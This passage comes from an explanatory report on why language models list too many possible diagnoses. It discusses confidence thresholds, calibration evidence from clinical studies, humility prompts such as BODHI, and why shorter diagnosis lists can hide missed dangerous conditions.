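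The rule also checks only that there is a laboratory result, not that the result supports the diagnosis. It would pass a wrong diagnosis based on a misread blood test, and could block a sound one that needs no laboratory work. It doesn't remove weak causes from a list either.

Yin then replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. If a finding is missing, the program calculates the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. One patient's range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing result was. This check is better because it shows whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion. However, few illnesses have a validated score like this, and there is none for the checkout.

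### Stating a threshold

Another remedy is to ask for a probability for each cause and state how probable a cause must be to appear in the answer. OpenAI has proposed stating such a threshold in the prompt for questions with one answer. With the checkout's original probabilities, the same beliefs give very different lists:

| Threshold | Causes named | Chance of missing the true cause | Average number of false causes |
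|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Release | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | Release, database | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.10 | Release, database, certificate, network | 0.08 | 3.08 |

If the threshold is above 0.40, the model should name nothing. Moving the threshold lets the reader choose between more false leads and more missed causes, but it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

Using a threshold works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. The overconfident model considered earlier gives the release a probability of 0.90 and each of the other causes 0.025. With a threshold of 0.10, it names only the release, which is a guess, when it should list four causes.

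The model must also apply the threshold, and small models barely do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when they should have abstained more.

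Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models do somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B responded to a stated threshold but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

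Training hasn't reliably taught models to follow confidence thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any threshold, and cites earlier work arguing that a single model lacks the capacity to do well at every threshold. A model that Moon trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

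It is safer to have the model state its probabilities and let an ordinary program apply the threshold. Moon tried this after correcting the probabilities against questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the program answered 46% of questions and was right on 71% of those, while models told to answer or abstain answered only 7% and were right on 82% of those. But when the program used a correction from one set of questions on another set, its results at a threshold of 0.75 were sometimes worse than never answering. For a diagnosis, the program would drop every cause below the threshold, but Moon's questions had one answer each, so the gains may not carry over to lists of causes.

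### Are diagnostic probabilities good enough?

The probabilities stated by the best recent models may be accurate enough to help decide when to act on a single diagnosis. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients with joint and related diseases, and 5 to 18 possible diagnoses for each. In the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was listed, GPT-6 Sol chose it 76.9% of the time and gave its choices an average probability of 0.81. All 23 choices to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90 were correct.

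Other models were less reliable. When the decision model Jev gave an answer a probability of at least 0.90, that answer was right 98.5% of the time on examination questions but only 84.6% of the time on these patients. An evaluator who had checked Jev's calibration on the examination would have trusted it too much in the clinic.

A threshold can remove improbable causes from a list, but it can't add a correct diagnosis that is missing. Madrid-García and colleagues tested models on another 18 cases in which no option was correct. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave at least one wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.90 or more. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those cases.

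The researchers checked only the probability of the diagnosis each model chose. The length of a list usually depends on whether the second, third and fourth causes deserve a probability of 0.05 or 0.20, so the accuracy of those probabilities matters most for over-inclusion. An evaluator could test this by collecting all the causes that a model put between 0.10 and 0.20 and counting how many were true.

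*Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, had an average calibration error of 0.275, larger than the threshold for naming two checkout causes. Its calibration was worst for the most critical conditions. The system therefore ranks diagnoses and adds a severity label, rather than using the probability as the main signal.

Asking a model for several guesses with their probabilities can help. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced calibration error. It is also safer to express likelihood in numbers than in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions of likelihood, so a model may interpret "leave out unlikely causes" differently from the person who wrote it.

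### Prompts that ask for humility

BODHI, a framework from an international team led by MIT, uses prompts to make medical models less overconfident. Arslan, Benke and colleagues tested it in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (*BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, March 2026). The model goes through each case twice. In the first pass, it estimates its uncertainty, looks for gaps in the information, writes one or two questions and notes any signs of danger, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*. In the second, it writes its answer in one of four styles, depending on its confidence and the complexity of the case.

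The test used 200 difficult medical scenarios and two small models, both now old. The share of GPT-4.1-mini's answers with an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3%, and its overall quality score rose from 2.5% to 19.1%. For GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 0% to 73.5%, but the quality score rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Both models' communication scores fell by about 12 points.

BODHI clearly makes these models ask more questions, and a good question can lead to evidence that shortens a list of diagnoses. But Arslan and colleagues' summary of the results doesn't include the number of unsupported diagnoses, and the framework may well increase that number. Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* lists exploring alternative diagnoses among its aims. Maximin Lange, one of the developers, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that a humble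 system "surfaces the differential" (the list of possible diagnoses).

Whether prompting a model to consider alternatives helps depends on the error the model already tends to make. In *MentalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named too few disorders in the ambiguous cases, so such a prompt might have improved its answers. Gemma 3 27B usually added a wrong disorder even in clear cases, so the same prompt would probably have made its answers worse.

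Adding verbal hedges doesn't help a model that lists too many diagnoses. If it says "It might be the release, the database, the certificate or the network, but I can't be sure," the engineer still has four things to check. Asking "When does the certificate expire?" helps her if the question replaces the list or helps her decide what to check first. A developer could test the BODHI prompt on cases with and without the fact that settles the diagnosis, and count both questions and diagnoses. If the model still asked a question in 97% of the cases that already contained the fact, the prompt would have taught it to ask routinely rather than judge when a question is needed.

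Asking a model to be humble can also make it less accurate. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), adding a one-sentence request for humility to GPT-5's instructions on a web research test made it escalate conflicts in the evidence 28 percentage points more often but lowered its accuracy by 6 points. Instructions may sometimes not be enough to make a model humble. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, tried various instructions in preliminary tests and found that the models still lacked humility.

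### Why a shorter list proves little

Training models and rewording questions can both shorten lists of diagnoses considerably, but the shorter lists can omit dangerous conditions. The model that Li and colleagues trained on emergency records missed almost half of these conditions, and the rewritten questions in *Green Shielding* made models miss more of them than the original questions did.

Average scores can hide this loss. If a model cuts its list of possible causes for the checkout failures from four to just the release, its average precision and F1 both rise, even though it has no new information about the failures and misses the true cause far more often.

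The loss is worse when the list omits a deadly illness. In the earlier example, the illness had a probability of 0.03, and catching it did 99 times as much good as a needless test did harm. Leaving it out avoids a needless test in 97% of patients, which makes the list more precise. But the expected net loss per patient is 0.03 × 99 − 0.97 = 2, equivalent to the harm from two needless tests.

To tell whether a model has improved at diagnosis, an evaluator should compare lists of the same length. Suppose two models shorten the four-cause list to two. One keeps the release and the database, and its list includes the true cause in 65 of 100 failures. The other keeps two causes at random, and its list includes the true cause in only 46. The lists are equally short, but the second model ignored how probable each cause was.

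Even the first model has only shortened its old list sensibly, and an evaluator could do the same by deleting the last two causes. Training has improved the diagnosis only if the new two-cause lists contain the true cause more often than the first two entries on the old lists did. The evaluator should also compare them on dangerous conditions alone, because a gain on common causes can hide a loss on dangerous ones in the average.
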